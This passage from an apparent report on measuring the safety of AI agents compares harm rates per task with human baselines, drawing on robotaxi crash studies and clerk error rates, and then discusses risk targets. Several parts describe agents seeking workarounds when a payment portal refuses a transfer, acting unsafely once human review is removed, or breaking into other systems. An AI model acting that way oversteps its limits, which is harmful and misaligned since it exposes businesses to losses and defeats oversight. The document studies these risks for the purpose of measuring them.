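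Zhao makes a related distinction between tests that look for faults and tests that estimate how often failures will occur. Hard cases suit the first kind, but they can also be used in the second if the tester records how much more common they are in the test than in use and reweights the results. The developer of the invoice agent could test 10,000 invoices of each of the three types, then combine the error rates using each type's share of the real work. Only 1% of real invoices involve new bank details for a known supplier, so a random sample of 30,000 would contain only about 300 of them and give far less information about the dangerous cases.

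### Deciding what counts as a demand

A developer can also change the rate by choosing what counts as a demand. If every invoice counts, easy invoices dilute the rate as before. A very narrow definition can be worse. If the developer counts only the changes of bank details that the agent flagged as suspicious, the fraudulent requests it missed disappear from both the numerator and the denominator, and the agent looks safer the less fraud it notices. The definition should use facts that someone can check without the agent, such as whether the account number on the invoice matches the one on file.

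Those facts also have to be available without knowing the right answer. Tunctürk and colleagues sorted substances by the number of hazard statements in the official record, which is what their agents had to find. They acknowledge that a company sorting incoming requests this way would need a substitute it could observe, such as the size of the molecule. It is also hard to tell from a log whether a safe path existed, since somebody has to work out what else the agent could have done.

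People can disagree even about categories that seem factual. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sorted 536 tools agents can call into five classes of reversibility. R0 is for read-only calls, R1 for changes the user can undo exactly, and R2 for changes the user can reverse apart from a small, acceptable difference. R3 includes destructive changes within a closed system, and R4, the least reversible class, includes any intended delivery of content to outsiders. They put 333 tools (62.1%) in R0 and 115 (21.5%) in R4. Sufi then reviewed a sample of 150 tools with the help of AI suggestions and rated 148. Of these ratings, 75 matched the original class, 67 were higher and 6 were lower. The original classification put 34 of the sampled tools in R4, while the review put 65 there. If each call to an R4 tool counted as a demand and agents used all the sampled tools equally, Sufi's ratings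 would nearly double the denominator and, for the same number of harm events, nearly halve the rate.

A list of tools is also a poor guide to how often agents use them. Only 0.8% of real tool calls appeared irreversible to Anthropic, far below the share of R4 tools in the catalogue. The two figures rest on different definitions, but an agent that can send email may still use most of its calls to read files.

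Whether a call is dangerous can depend on what the agent did earlier. For example, sending a message can leak salaries if the agent has already read the payroll. Waghmare and Sufi tested a rule that applies once an agent has read data. The rule reclassifies a call as R4 if it could send data out, unless the destination is on an approved list. On recorded runs, it would have required approval for all 29 attack actions they could identify, compared with 18 under a simple rule that required approval for every write. All 11 extra cases depended on treating web page retrieval as a possible leak, so anyone who considered it harmless would have missed those demands.

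Agents also create some of their own demands. According to Anthropic, 12% of the stops that Claude Code initiates are to ask for missing credentials, tokens or access. Asking is usually the right thing to do, but a successful request creates opportunities for harm that did not exist before. For example, an invoice agent that obtains a login for the supplier database can corrupt the bank details for every future payment. Cars also create some of their own demands, since a car that follows too closely meets more emergencies, but a car cannot gain new controls during a journey.

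The rate of harm per demand can fall while total harm rises, because a new release may meet dangerous situations more often. For example, suppose the current release meets one dangerous situation per 100 invoices and does harm in 1% of them. A new release looks for a workaround whenever the payment portal refuses a transfer, so it meets ten such situations per 100 invoices but does harm in only 0.5% of them. The rate per demand has halved, yet harm per invoice is five times as high. The developer should therefore publish the number of demands per task alongside the rate of harm per demand. The AURA-Eval design cannot detect this change, because it places every model at the same decision point.

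Finally, the list will miss some situations. The developer can add a "none of the above" category and estimate its share with a formula that Tunctürk and colleagues use for uncertain profiles. If m of M logged tasks fall into a category, its expected share lies between m/(M + s) and (m + s)/(M + s), where s is a small number that the assessor chooses in advance to represent prior ignorance. With s = 2 and no invoices in this category among 500 logged, the upper value is 2/502, or 0.4%. At that share, if half of the invoices in the category led to wrong payments, they would add about 200 wrong payments per 100,000 invoices, ten times the agent's measured rate. If there were still none after 200,000 invoices, the same calculation would add only 0.5 per 100,000.

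This calculation works only if new situations end up in the new category. A novel fraud may look exactly like a routine bill, and an automatic sorting rule would then file it under known suppliers, so somebody also has to read samples from the familiar categories.

### Weighting by what is at stake

Counting demands still gives a €40 payment and a €400,000 payment equal weight. One remedy is to divide the money lost by the money the agent handled. If the invoice agent's 200,000 invoices total €300 million and its 40 wrong payments total €60,000, it misdirects €200 for every €1 million it handles. The total invoiced, like the number of invoices, comes from outside the agent and is already in the accounts. But one more wrong payment of €600,000 would raise the rate to €2,200 per million, so the rate can jump from quarter to quarter without any change in the agent. It also leaves out leaked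 data, which has no invoiced value. A weighted rate is therefore useful alongside separate rates for each severity tier, but a poor replacement for them.

Weighting for access and oversight is also difficult because an agent may behave differently when the stakes change. Shang and colleagues took scenarios that models had handled safely and removed any chance to review the action before it took effect. The model then acted unsafely in 45 of 86 cases. When they instead increased the number of people or things affected, it acted unsafely in 14 of 78. A developer therefore cannot test the invoice agent with a clerk approving each payment, then estimate the risk without approvals by multiplying the old error rate by the larger loss. Supervised and unsupervised payments need to be separate situation types, each with its own measured chance of harm.

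Insurers face the same choice of unit, since a premium is a price per unit of exposure, but most have not developed a unit for agents. According to Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage*, technology companies can add AI to a standard liability policy at a price based on revenue, headcount, industry and past claims, with no assessment of how the model behaves. Revenue is easy to audit, but insurers cannot use it to distinguish a company whose agent drafts emails from one whose agent sends bank transfers.

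The Edinburgh Futures Institute suggests premiums that rise with use, for example per API call (one request to the model) or per decision. Inflated counts are less of a problem here than for a safety rate, because a customer who pays per call has no reason to make extra ones. But the premium could still rise when the harm does not. The release of the invoice agent that opens attachments page by page would cost more to insure, although it makes the same number of wrong payments.

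*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) makes a more detailed proposal. Its unit is an episode that links one customer, one task and the full record of the agent's actions with the assets exposed. Each action's score is its irreversibility multiplied by a weighted sum of other features, such as how far the damage could spread. A read-only action has zero irreversibility, so it scores zero. This stops read-only actions from padding the count and distorting a per-action rate. However, opening a payroll file also scores zero, and the danger shows up in the score only if a later action sends the contents out.

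In a simulated portfolio, pricing by episode instead of charging a flat price per product reduced the average pricing error from $17,700 to $569. Xu and colleagues generated the losses from their own rules because no closed claim histories for AI agents exist yet, so the result mainly shows how much customers would differ if those rules were right. On 5,000 recorded programming runs, the action score separated riskier from safer runs only modestly, at 0.637, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

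None of these units solves the problem of losses that occur together. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) estimates that three companies supply the models for 80% of the market, so one flaw could affect thousands of policyholders in the same week. Insurers currently respond with exclusions and payout limits in the tens of millions of dollars. Xu and colleagues also conclude that a general-purpose agent is not insurable by itself. An insurer can cover an agent that has a defined role, fixed permissions and a history of comparable runs. A developer needs the same three things to list situations and estimate how often each one occurs.

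## The human baseline

The invoice agent makes 20 wrong payments per 100,000 invoices. To judge whether that is acceptable, the developer needs to know how many a clerk would make with the same invoices. A human baseline is the measured rate of the same harm when people do the same work under comparable conditions. Without one, the developer can't apply a criterion such as positive risk balance. Researchers who study driving have spent about ten years building their baseline, even though they started with police records, official mileage estimates and a shared idea of what a crash is.

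### How Waymo built its benchmark

*Automated Vehicle Crash Rate Comparison Using Naturalistic Data* (Blanco, Atwood and colleagues, 2016) was an early attempt. It compared Google's test cars with national rates from police reports and also examined situations that lead to unreported crashes. Cruise, a robotaxi company that stopped driverless operations in 2023, wanted a baseline closer to its own service. Its *Human ridehail crash rate benchmark* describes a study of 5.6 million miles driven by human ride-hail drivers. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared Waymo's and Cruise's cars with human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco. Per mile, Waymo's cars crashed less often than the human drivers, and Cruise's crashed far more often.

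The largest comparison now comes from Waymo itself. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. They were involved in 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have been over the same distance. Waymo (2026) had reported a 94% reduction three months and some 50 million miles earlier. The newer figure is based on only three crashes, compared with about 58 expected from the human benchmark. If the benchmark is treated as exact, the 95% interval for the reduction is 85% to 99%. The cars were in about 180 crashes with any reported injury, 82% fewer than the expected 1,020.

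To calculate the expected number, Waymo starts with state records of police-reported crashes and official estimates of miles driven in the counties where it operates. It keeps only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways, where its driverless cars have covered few miles. It then weights the human rate by where its own cars drive, since dense districts have more crashes per mile. Suppose people have 6 injury crashes per million miles in a city centre and 2 in the suburbs, and do a fifth of their driving in the centre. Their average is 2.8. A fleet that does 70% of its driving in the centre should be compared with a benchmark of 4.8. If that fleet had 3.5 injury crashes per million miles, it would look worse than people before the adjustment and better after it.

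Reporting standards also have to match. Until 2025, federal rules required robotaxi companies to report almost any contact, and in 41% of Waymo's reported collisions with other vehicles or objects, every vehicle's velocity changed by less than 1 mph. Human drivers often don't report crashes. Waymo uses a US government estimate that people don't report 32% of injury crashes to police, so it divides the recorded human rate by 0.68. Without this correction, the 82% reduction would be about 74%. Waymo doesn't correct the human rates for serious injuries or airbag deployments, so those comparisons probably make human drivers look slightly safer than they are.

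Crash rates are also easy to confuse with crashed-vehicle rates. In 2022 the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. A robotaxi company counts every crash that one of its cars is in, so its rate is a crashed-vehicle rate. If an analyst compared it with the crash rate, a fleet as safe as the average driver would look almost 1.8 times as dangerous.

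Waymo still can't adjust for time of day, even though crash rates are generally higher late at night, because official mileage comes as an annual average.

### Results by crash type and city

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) sorted crashes into eleven groups, which Waymo still uses. In the June 2026 data, Waymo's cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark predicts, but the reduction varied by crash type. They were in 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, 96% fewer than the predicted 404, and in 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, 48% fewer than the predicted 169. Front-to-rear collisions made up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes but only about a sixth of those expected from human drivers.

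Researchers can compare the mix of crashes even without mileage data. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) does this for every company that files federal crash reports, but it gives no rates. A crash type becomes a smaller share of the total if its rate falls by a larger percentage than the overall rate. The same method could suit a company that has lists of errors by its clerks and its agent but no reliable counts of how much work each did. If duplicate payments made up 50% of the clerks' errors and 10% of the agent's, the company would know which types of error to investigate, but not whether the agent was safer.

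The results by city show how strongly a comparison with human drivers depends on which drivers are in the benchmark. Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 90% below the benchmark in San Francisco and 71% below it in Phoenix. Waymo's own rates were similar, at 0.67 per million miles in San Francisco and 0.56 in Phoenix, but the benchmarks were 6.71 and 1.95. Most of the difference between 90% and 71% therefore comes from the human drivers.

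### The independent study

In *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, dealt with the reporting problem by removing the robotaxi crashes that nobody would have reported had a person been driving. It left the human figures as the police recorded them. The researchers began with 1,692 federal records from July 2021 to December 2024, many of them duplicates. They had 736 after removing the duplicates and any incidents that happened off public roads, involved manual driving or were not crashes.

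The three researchers then read the narrative of every incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. If no two agreed, all three discussed the case. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 incidents, or 22%, and counted each "maybe" as a "yes", which raises the robotaxis' crash rate. Of these incidents, 64 involved Waymo cars without a human driver, which had covered about 50 million miles. That is 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% lower than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas.

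Waymo's crash rate was lower than human drivers' by 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, but that figure is based on two crashes. Differences in police reporting may explain part of the variation, since Arizona requires drivers to report damage above $300 and California above $1,000. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that other companies don't publish their driverless mileage, so their crash rates can't be calculated.

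Both approaches show that Waymo's cars crash less than human drivers, but their estimates of the human crash rate in San Francisco differ by a factor of about five. Teoh and colleagues calculate 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo's benchmark is 6.71. Adjusting for under-reporting, by dividing by 0.68, raises the lower figure to 1.87. The rest of the gap presumably comes mostly from geography, because the IIHS area includes quieter suburbs and Waymo weights its benchmark towards the streets its cars use. Both are defensible estimates of how often people crash in San Francisco.

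The IIHS study is also not fully independent of Waymo. It uses Waymo's mileage, and two of its authors worked with Waymo researchers to write Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues' *RAVE checklist* (2025), a guide to such comparisons. This overlap is understandable, since few people work on this problem, but an error in the shared mileage would affect both results.

### Which human?

Waymo and IIHS compare the cars with everyone who drives in an area. This average is the right comparison for estimating whether robotaxis reduce injuries on today's roads, but it includes people who shouldn't be driving. According to Koopman (2024), a specialist in automated vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, 28% of US road deaths involve alcohol or other impairment. Assuming impaired drivers cover 1% of all miles, the death rate per mile for everyone else would be 73% of the average. A car 20% safer than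 the average driver would then be 10% more dangerous than an unimpaired driver.

Regulators mostly set the baseline at a competent and careful driver. In Britain, the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* explains that "careful and competent" is already the legal benchmark for judging human driving. The UK government's *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* describes this driver by behaviour, such as anticipating hazards and adapting to road conditions. Waymo uses a related model, of an unimpaired driver whose eyes are on the conflict, to assess how well its system avoids collisions. It can't calculate a crash rate for such drivers because nobody knows how many miles people drive in that state.

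Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, argue that a lower average rate is necessary but insufficient. They also want automated cars to avoid negligence, defined as taking less care than an ordinarily prudent person would in the same circumstances. Under their proposal, the manufacturer is liable for any crash its automated car causes if an attentive, sober human driver would have avoided the harm, however good the fleet's average is. Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* applies a similar test to a Waymo crash near a school in Santa Monica. The important question there was whether the car had been cautious enough for a chaotic school drop-off, which a fast reaction at the last moment would not settle.

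All three comparators have equivalents in office and software work:

| Comparator | Bookkeeper | Programmer | System administrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average worker | Wrong payments per 100,000 invoices by all current staff, including temps and the month-end rush | Share of all released changes that cause a failure | Outages per 1,000 changes by everyone with access |
| Competent and careful worker | The same rate for trained clerks who follow the payment procedure | The same share for engineers who know the code and test it | The same rate for staff working from a reviewed plan |
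| Reasonable worker, case by case | Would a prudent clerk have phoned the supplier before paying a new account? | Would a prudent programmer have run the tests first? | Would a prudent administrator have checked which server was about to be wiped? |

The choice of baseline can decide whether the invoice agent passes. Suppose the department's staff make 40 wrong payments per 100,000 invoices overall, while trained clerks outside the month-end rush make 15. If the agent makes 20, its error rate is half the department's but a third higher than the trained clerks'. An average across bookkeepers also includes the occasional embezzler, just as an average across drivers includes drunk drivers, so someone has to decide whether to count stolen money in the baseline.

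Unlike official mileage estimates, payment records usually show who did the work and when, so a company can calculate the error rate for careful clerks alone. It has to define that group in advance, by training and procedure. If it picked the clerks with the fewest errors last year, it would partly be selecting for luck, and the baseline would be too strict.

The case-by-case test needs no denominator, so a company can apply it to the agent's first wrong payment. Of the agent's 40 wrong payments, perhaps 25 went to new accounts that a prudent clerk would have checked, and 15 followed forgeries that would have fooled anyone. But the test can't replace a rate, because an agent that meets ten times as many convincing forgeries, after criminals have learned to target it, could make many more wrong payments and still pass the test on each of them.

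### Error rates for clerks

Published error rates for office work are scattered, and most describe mistakes rather than harm. The best evidence is for data entry. *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research* (Garza et al., 2025) pooled results from 93 papers published between 1978 and 2008. It found errors in 0.29% of fields when one person typed in the data, and in 0.14% when two people typed the same data and resolved any differences.

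A clerk who types ten fields per invoice at the first rate would make an error on nearly 3% of invoices. The invoice agent makes a wrong payment on 0.02%, but this doesn't make it 150 times as reliable, because a typing error doesn't always cause a wrong payment. An error in a description doesn't affect the payment, and the check digits in an international bank account number catch any single mistyped digit. To estimate the clerk's rate of wrong payments, the company would need to know which fields affect the payment and how many errors its other checks catch.

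Errors in welfare payments are closer to the harm that matters. In *Fraud and error in the benefit system* (2024), the UK Department for Work and Pensions estimated that official error, meaning mistakes and delays by public bodies, caused overpayments of 0.3% of benefit spending in the year to March 2024, or about £0.8 billion. That is roughly £3,000 for every £1 million paid, while the invoice agent misdirects €200 per €1 million. Deciding whether someone qualifies for a benefit is much harder than paying a bill, so the two rates are not closely comparable. The department's method, rechecking a random sample of claims, is more useful here than its estimate because it finds errors that nobody has complained about.

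Human reliability analysis estimates error rates where nobody has counted the errors. Engineers developed it for operators of nuclear plants and similar facilities. THERP, a method set out by Swain and Guttmann in their *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis* (1983), divides a job into small steps and assigns each an error probability from a table. For example, an operator choosing from a group of controls that differ only in their labels picks the wrong one about 3 times in 1,000. A second person who checks routine work from written materials misses an error about 1 time in 10. If choosing a supplier from a list resembles choosing a control, the first person picks the wrong supplier and the second misses it with a probability of 0.003 × 0.1 = 0.0003, or 30 times per 100,000 invoices.

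HEART, which Williams introduced in 1986, starts with the whole task and adjusts for poor conditions:

P = P₀ × Π[(Eᵢ − 1)Aᵢ + 1],

where P₀ is the usual error probability for that kind of task, Eᵢ is the most that condition i can multiply it by, and Aᵢ is how strongly the condition applies, from 0 to 1. A routine, well-practised task that people do quickly has a P₀ of 0.02, with a range from 0.007 to 0.045. Severe time pressure can multiply this by up to 11. If an analyst judges that a fifth of that effect applies at the month's end, the multiplier is 10 × 0.2 + 1 = 3 and the error probability is 0.06.

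THERP gives 30 errors per 100,000 invoices and HEART gives 6,000. The gap is partly because the THERP example includes a second person, while HEART also counts harmless errors that the clerk soon corrects. The analyst also had to guess which table entry fits an accounts department. These methods are useful for finding the weak step in a procedure, but they are a poor source for an acceptance criterion because the developer could reach almost any baseline by choosing a different entry.

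### Failures, reverts and outages in software

For software, the most widely used measure is the change failure rate, the share of releases that cause a failure needing immediate repair. DORA, a research programme at Google, surveys software teams about it every year. In its *Accelerate State of DevOps Report* (2024), the best group of teams estimated their rate at 5% and the worst at 40%. The denominator is the number of releases, and a release may contain one small change or a month of work, so a team that bundles ten changes into each release will report a higher rate than a team that releases the same changes one at a time.

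A company can instead count reverts, the changes that programmers later undo. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the share later reverted did not rise. This is good evidence against the fear that faster work would immediately fill the code with changes that had to be undone.

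The revert rate is weaker evidence about harm. Programmers revert a change when they notice a problem early and undoing the change is the easiest fix. If they find a fault after three months, other code usually depends on the change, so they write a repair and the original never counts as reverted. They also revert harmless changes, for instance because a launch has moved. The rate counts a data leak and a misaligned button as one event each, even though a revert can't recover leaked data. Reviewers with twice as much code to read may also notice fewer faults, which would hold the revert rate down while the number of faults went up.

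Even if reverts tracked harm perfectly, doubling the number of changes at the same revert rate would double the number of harmful changes. At a revert rate of 2%, 10,000 changes lead to 200 reverts and 20,000 lead to 400. Similarly, extra robotaxi trips add some crashes even if each mile is safer. Whether the added harm is acceptable depends on the value of the extra changes or trips.

Most published figures for system administrators are shares of outages. Google's *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016) attributes roughly 70% of outages to changes in a live system. The Uptime Institute, which studies data centres, reported in 2022 that nearly 40% of organisations had suffered a major outage caused by human error in the previous three years. If such outages are independent and equally likely at every organisation, that implies about 0.17 per organisation per year. This is 1 major outage in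 about 6,000 changes for an organisation that makes 1,000 changes a year, and 1 in about 120,000 for one that makes 20,000. The survey doesn't give the number of changes, so a developer could use it to support either baseline.

### Errors that nobody recorded

Waymo could correct for unreported crashes because the government had studied how many people fail to report them. Hardly any employer has studied how many of its clerks' errors go unreported. Suppose a company's records show 5 wrong payments among the 50,000 invoices that clerks paid last year, or 1 in 10,000. The agent's recorded rate of 1 in 5,000 is twice as high, but reviewers searched all of the agent's work, while the clerks' errors came to light only when a supplier complained. If an audit finds that complaints reveal a quarter of the clerks' errors, the true number is about 20, or 1 in 2,500, which is twice the agent's rate.

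The remedy is to have the same reviewers apply the same definition to random samples of human and agent work, without knowing which is which. Employees may reasonably fear that the audit is meant to evaluate them. A company that wants accurate data should probably promise not to use it for discipline, since employees who expect punishment have good reason to hide mistakes.

### Work that other people check

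A clerk's recorded error rate usually measures the clerk, an approver and the bank's fraud filter together. Comparing it with an agent's error rate is unfair to the agent if the agent works alone, and unfair to the clerk if a careful reviewer sees all the agent's payments. The company can compare the clerk and the agent either with the usual checks or without them. Including the checks is closer to the decision it has to make, as long as the approver stays equally alert, but an approver who has seen the agent handle 5,000 invoices correctly may stop reading them.

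Koopman and Widen describe a related error called risk subsidy. A manufacturer fits its cars with automatic emergency braking, which prevents many crashes, and then adds an automated driver that causes some. The cars can still be safer than the average older car, even though they would be safer still with the automated driver turned off. An accounts department could make the same mistake if it introduced an agent and a new check on bank details in the same month. If wrong payments fell by half, the check might account for the entire drop. The department could isolate the agent's effect only by comparing its results with those of clerks who also use the new check.

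Review by people can also fail badly. In August 2020 Citibank meant to pay interest to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon and sent them almost $900 million of its own money by mistake. Three people had approved the transfer, and all three misunderstood the same setting in the payment software. A baseline from any other year at that bank would have missed an error this large. Human averages include rare, enormous errors too, and most companies' records are too short to contain one.

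### Scale and unfamiliar harms

A department's clerks make different mistakes on different days, but copies of an agent share their faults, so an agent with the same average error rate may make its wrong payments all at once. Koopman and Widen point out that a faulty software update, or a power cut that disables traffic signals, can affect hundreds of automated cars simultaneously, which is unlikely to happen with human drivers. A baseline for such work should therefore include the worst day as well as the average. If clerks have never made more than 3 wrong payments in a day, an agent that makes 60 in one night has far exceeded their worst day, even if its yearly total is lower.

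Some agents do work that nobody did before, such as reading every email overnight and matching it against every contract. The nearest human baseline is whatever the company did instead, perhaps an annual check of 50 contracts. From this baseline, the developer can learn how many problems people missed but not how often people caused one. Burton's objection to GAMAB, that a fundamentally new technology has no predecessor to match, applies more strongly to these agents than to cars.

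For some harms the human rate is close to zero. Clerks looking for a missing invoice rarely, if ever, break into another company's computers, because they know it is a crime and they would lose their jobs. No accounts department counts such break-ins. Even if a company's clerks had paid a million invoices without one, the data would only show with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3 per million. An agent with one break-in per million invoices would meet that limit, but nobody would accept it. The developer therefore has to set an absolute limit for such harms instead of deriving one from the human rate.

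### One error in ten billion decisions

A popular argument holds that people are so reliable that AI systems have little hope of matching them soon. *Humans are very reliable agents*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong in 2022, starts with about one traffic death per 100 million miles driven in the United States. It assumes that a driver makes 100 decisions per mile, which gives one fatal error in ten billion decisions. The essay contrasts this with text-generation models that reached 99.997%, or one failure in about 33,000. (It also writes ten billion to one as 99.999999999%, which has one nine too many.)

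The essay presents its numbers as rough estimates, but the result depends entirely on a quantity nobody has measured. It also depends on which harm counts, as the IIHS figures for human drivers show:

| Assumed decisions per mile | One death in | One injury crash in | One police-reported crash in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 million decisions | 670,000 | 250,000 |
| 100 | 10 billion | 67 million | 25 million |
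| 1,000 | 100 billion | 670 million | 250 million |

The same drivers on the same roads can have a failure rate of one in 250,000 or one in 100 billion, depending on the unit of exposure. An agent's failure rate per action likewise depends on what counts as an action, so comparing it with a driver's failure rate per decision would not show which is more reliable.

Readers of the essay objected that most of a driver's decisions aren't matters of life and death, because the driver can correct a bad one with the next. Someone who drifts out of a lane usually steers back, and wide lanes, barriers and other drivers' braking also help prevent crashes. The one-in-ten-billion figure therefore measures a whole system that tolerates mistakes, while the 99.997% figure describes single outputs of a model without safeguards. A fair comparison would be between the raw error rates of drivers and the model,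 or between road deaths and the harm the model causes after people and software have caught what mistakes they can.

The essay's estimate for spoken language has a similar weakness. It assumes that about one news story a year reports a McDonald's worker abusing a customer with slurs, and that journalists hear of 10% of such incidents. With 70 million customers a day, that is one incident per 2.5 billion customers. If journalists heard of 1 in 1,000, it would be one per 25 million. The essay's main point still holds. People seldom cause catastrophes even in open, messy surroundings, and a benchmark on which 99.9% is an excellent score can't show whether a machine does as well.

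### Trials on the same tasks

If the records are too poor, the developer can produce a baseline by giving people and the agent the same tasks, tools, time limits and graders. For example, both should see the same outdated supplier list and have the same chance to phone someone. Graders shouldn't know whether a person or the agent did the work. This trial controls for task difficulty better than any historical records can, and it uses one definition of harm throughout.

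The weakness of a trial with clerks is its small size. At 1 wrong payment per 5,000 invoices, a trial with 2,000 invoices would produce 0.4 wrong payments on average, and paying clerks to process more is expensive. As in tests of the agent alone, the developer can learn more from the same number of invoices by filling the trial with dangerous cases and reweighting the results. On 1,000 invoices that change a known supplier's bank details, the agent would make about 11 wrong payments, so the trial would show a clear difference if clerks made 40. Clerks may also be more suspicious in a trial than in their normal work, particularly after they have spotted a few fake invoices, which would make the measured human error rate too low.

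Waymo's researchers ran a version of the matched trial in simulation. They reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and put their system in the place of the drivers involved. The system avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is impressive, but the sample includes only cases where people failed, so it can't reveal situations that people handle easily and the system doesn't. Replaying only the clerks' 20 known mistakes to the agent would introduce the same bias, so a developer should also replay a much larger random sample of invoices that the clerks paid correctly.

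### People with AI, and the previous release

The realistic alternative to an agent is now often a person who uses AI. In DORA's 2024 survey, about three quarters of respondents relied on AI for some of their daily work. Older human error rates therefore describe a way of working that is disappearing, and new ones will reflect the combined performance of people and software. A company deciding whether to let an agent pay invoices alone would learn most from a trial with three groups: clerks without AI, clerks who approve or correct the agent's proposals, and the agent alone. If these groups made 40, 10 and 20 wrong payments per 100,000 invoices, respectively, the agent alone would make fewer errors than clerks without AI, but a company whose clerks already checked the agent's proposals would double its errors by removing them.

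Waymo reports a similar comparison with better-equipped people. In an analysis of insurance claims over 25 million miles, its cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of recent car models. Limiting the comparison to newer cars hardly changed the result. With language models, comparing the agent to a better-equipped person might change the result a lot, because the person gets the same technology as the agent.

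The previous release is the easiest baseline to measure and often the most precise. The developer already has its logs, and the same reviewers can apply the same definitions to the same kinds of invoice. If reviewers miss a fifth of errors for both releases, the ratio of the two measured error rates is still correct. The developer can also run both releases on identical copies of last month's invoices and review only the invoices where the results differ.

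Comparing a new release with its predecessor supports a claim that the new one is no worse, which is of little use if the old one was never acceptable. It also allows the agent to get worse gradually. If the developer treats an increase in wrong payments of up to 5% as too small to matter, ten releases that each use the full allowance would all pass, but the agent would end up making 63% more wrong payments than it did at the start. Also comparing each release with a fixed reference version prevents this, provided the reference can still run with current tools.

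Even in driving, the problem of measuring each release separately remains unsolved. Waymo's published figures pool the miles driven by all its software versions, because splitting them by version would leave too few crashes for a comparison. The 95% reduction therefore covers many versions and is weighted towards the recent ones, which drove most of the miles. Waymo uses separate acceptance criteria and tests to decide whether a new version may go on the road, then uses the crash record to check whether that process worked.

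## Setting the residual-risk target

Comparing releases with a fixed reference version keeps an agent from getting gradually worse, but somebody still has to decide how safe it must be to begin with. Suppose a software company sells the invoice agent to 1,000 businesses whose clerks make 2 wrong payments per 10,000 invoices. The company requires the agent to halve that rate, so the acceptance criterion is

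λ_A = λ_H / k = (2 per 10,000) / 2 = 1 per 10,000.

The agent's current error rate, 20 per 100,000, is the same as the clerks', so it would satisfy GAMAB. But the company would still have to halve the agent's error rate before release.

The 1,000 businesses together receive 50 million invoices a year, so an agent that just meets the criterion makes 5,000 wrong payments a year, or about 14 a day. An accounts manager with 50,000 invoices a year can expect five wrong payments instead of the ten that clerks would make, and will probably be pleased. A bank that handles transfers for all the businesses will notice thousands of misdirected payments from a single product.

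### Risk per task and total risk

The expected number of harm events is H = r × V, where r is the rate per task and V is the number of tasks. Limiting r does not limit V, so H can still grow as the number of tasks increases.

If the agent only takes over the clerks' 50 million invoices, wrong payments fall from 10,000 a year to 5,000. But cheap processing can also create work. Suppliers who used to bill monthly, to spare their customers paperwork, might start billing for every delivery and raise the volume to 150 million. The agent would then make 15,000 wrong payments, 5,000 more than the clerks did, even though it handles each invoice twice as safely. With subscript 0 for the clerks and 1 for the agent, the change is

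ΔH = −(r₀ − r₁)V₀ + r₁(V₁ − V₀) = −5,000 + 10,000 = +5,000.

At half the error rate, the total rises as soon as the volume more than doubles.

The count of wrong payments overstates the damage here, because the same money is now spread over three times as many bills. If the average wrong payment is a third as large, the agent misdirects half as much money as the clerks did. The count needs no such adjustment when the extra work is new. Suppose clerks had time to send payment reminders to 1 million customers and attached someone else's statement to 2 in 10,000 reminders. An agent that sends 10 million reminders, because each costs almost nothing, will leak 1,000 statements at half the clerks' error rate, compared with the 200 they leaked.

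The human baseline applies only to work the agent takes over. Nobody would have sent the other 9 million reminders, so the 900 leaks they cause must be justified by the benefit of those extra reminders instead.

A regulator or insurer could cap the total number of wrong payments directly. A cap of 2,000 a year would require a rate of 0.4 per 10,000 at 50 million invoices and 0.13 per 10,000 at 150 million, so the supplier would have to improve the agent as it sold more. Such a cap works badly when applied to each company separately, because two suppliers with 25 million invoices each could make 4,000 wrong payments between them, twice as many as one supplier with all 50 million.

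### Relative, absolute and tiered targets

The invoice criterion is a relative target: it starts from the human baseline and demands a given improvement. The margin k is a choice, and for cars the suggestions differ enormously. Koopman and Widen cite a 2017 report by Kalra and Groves, of the research organisation RAND, that popularised the idea of releasing automated cars once they are 10% safer than human drivers. They also cite a study by Liu and colleagues, which found that being four to five times as safe as a human driver might be tolerable, while broad acceptance would take a hundredfold improvement. Applied to the clerks' rate, these margins give:

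| Required improvement | Wrong payments per 10,000 invoices | Per year at 50 million invoices |
|---|---|---|
| 10% fewer errors | 1.8 | 9,000 |
| Twice as safe | 1 | 5,000 |
| Four to five times as safe | 0.4 to 0.5 | 2,000 to 2,500 |
| A hundred times as safe | 0.02 | 100 |

People may well demand less of an agent that occasionally pays the wrong account than of a car that can kill them, so the larger margins may not apply to the agent.

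A relative target adjusts to the difficulty of the work, but any error in the baseline carries over to it. If the clerks' records contain only a quarter of their mistakes, the target is four times as strict as the company intended. The company also has to update the target as clerks start to work with AI.

An absolute target limits harm regardless of how much people cause, as MEM does for deaths. For harms that clerks almost never cause, such as break-ins, the target has to be based on how much harm somebody is willing to accept. If the supplier's insurer will cover one loss above €1 million every 20 years, then at 50 million invoices a year the limit is one such loss per billion invoices.

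Targets tiered by severity can combine both approaches. The limits below are illustrative and cover only financial losses from wrong payments:

| Loss per wrong payment | Target | Allowed per year at 50 million invoices | Largest possible yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
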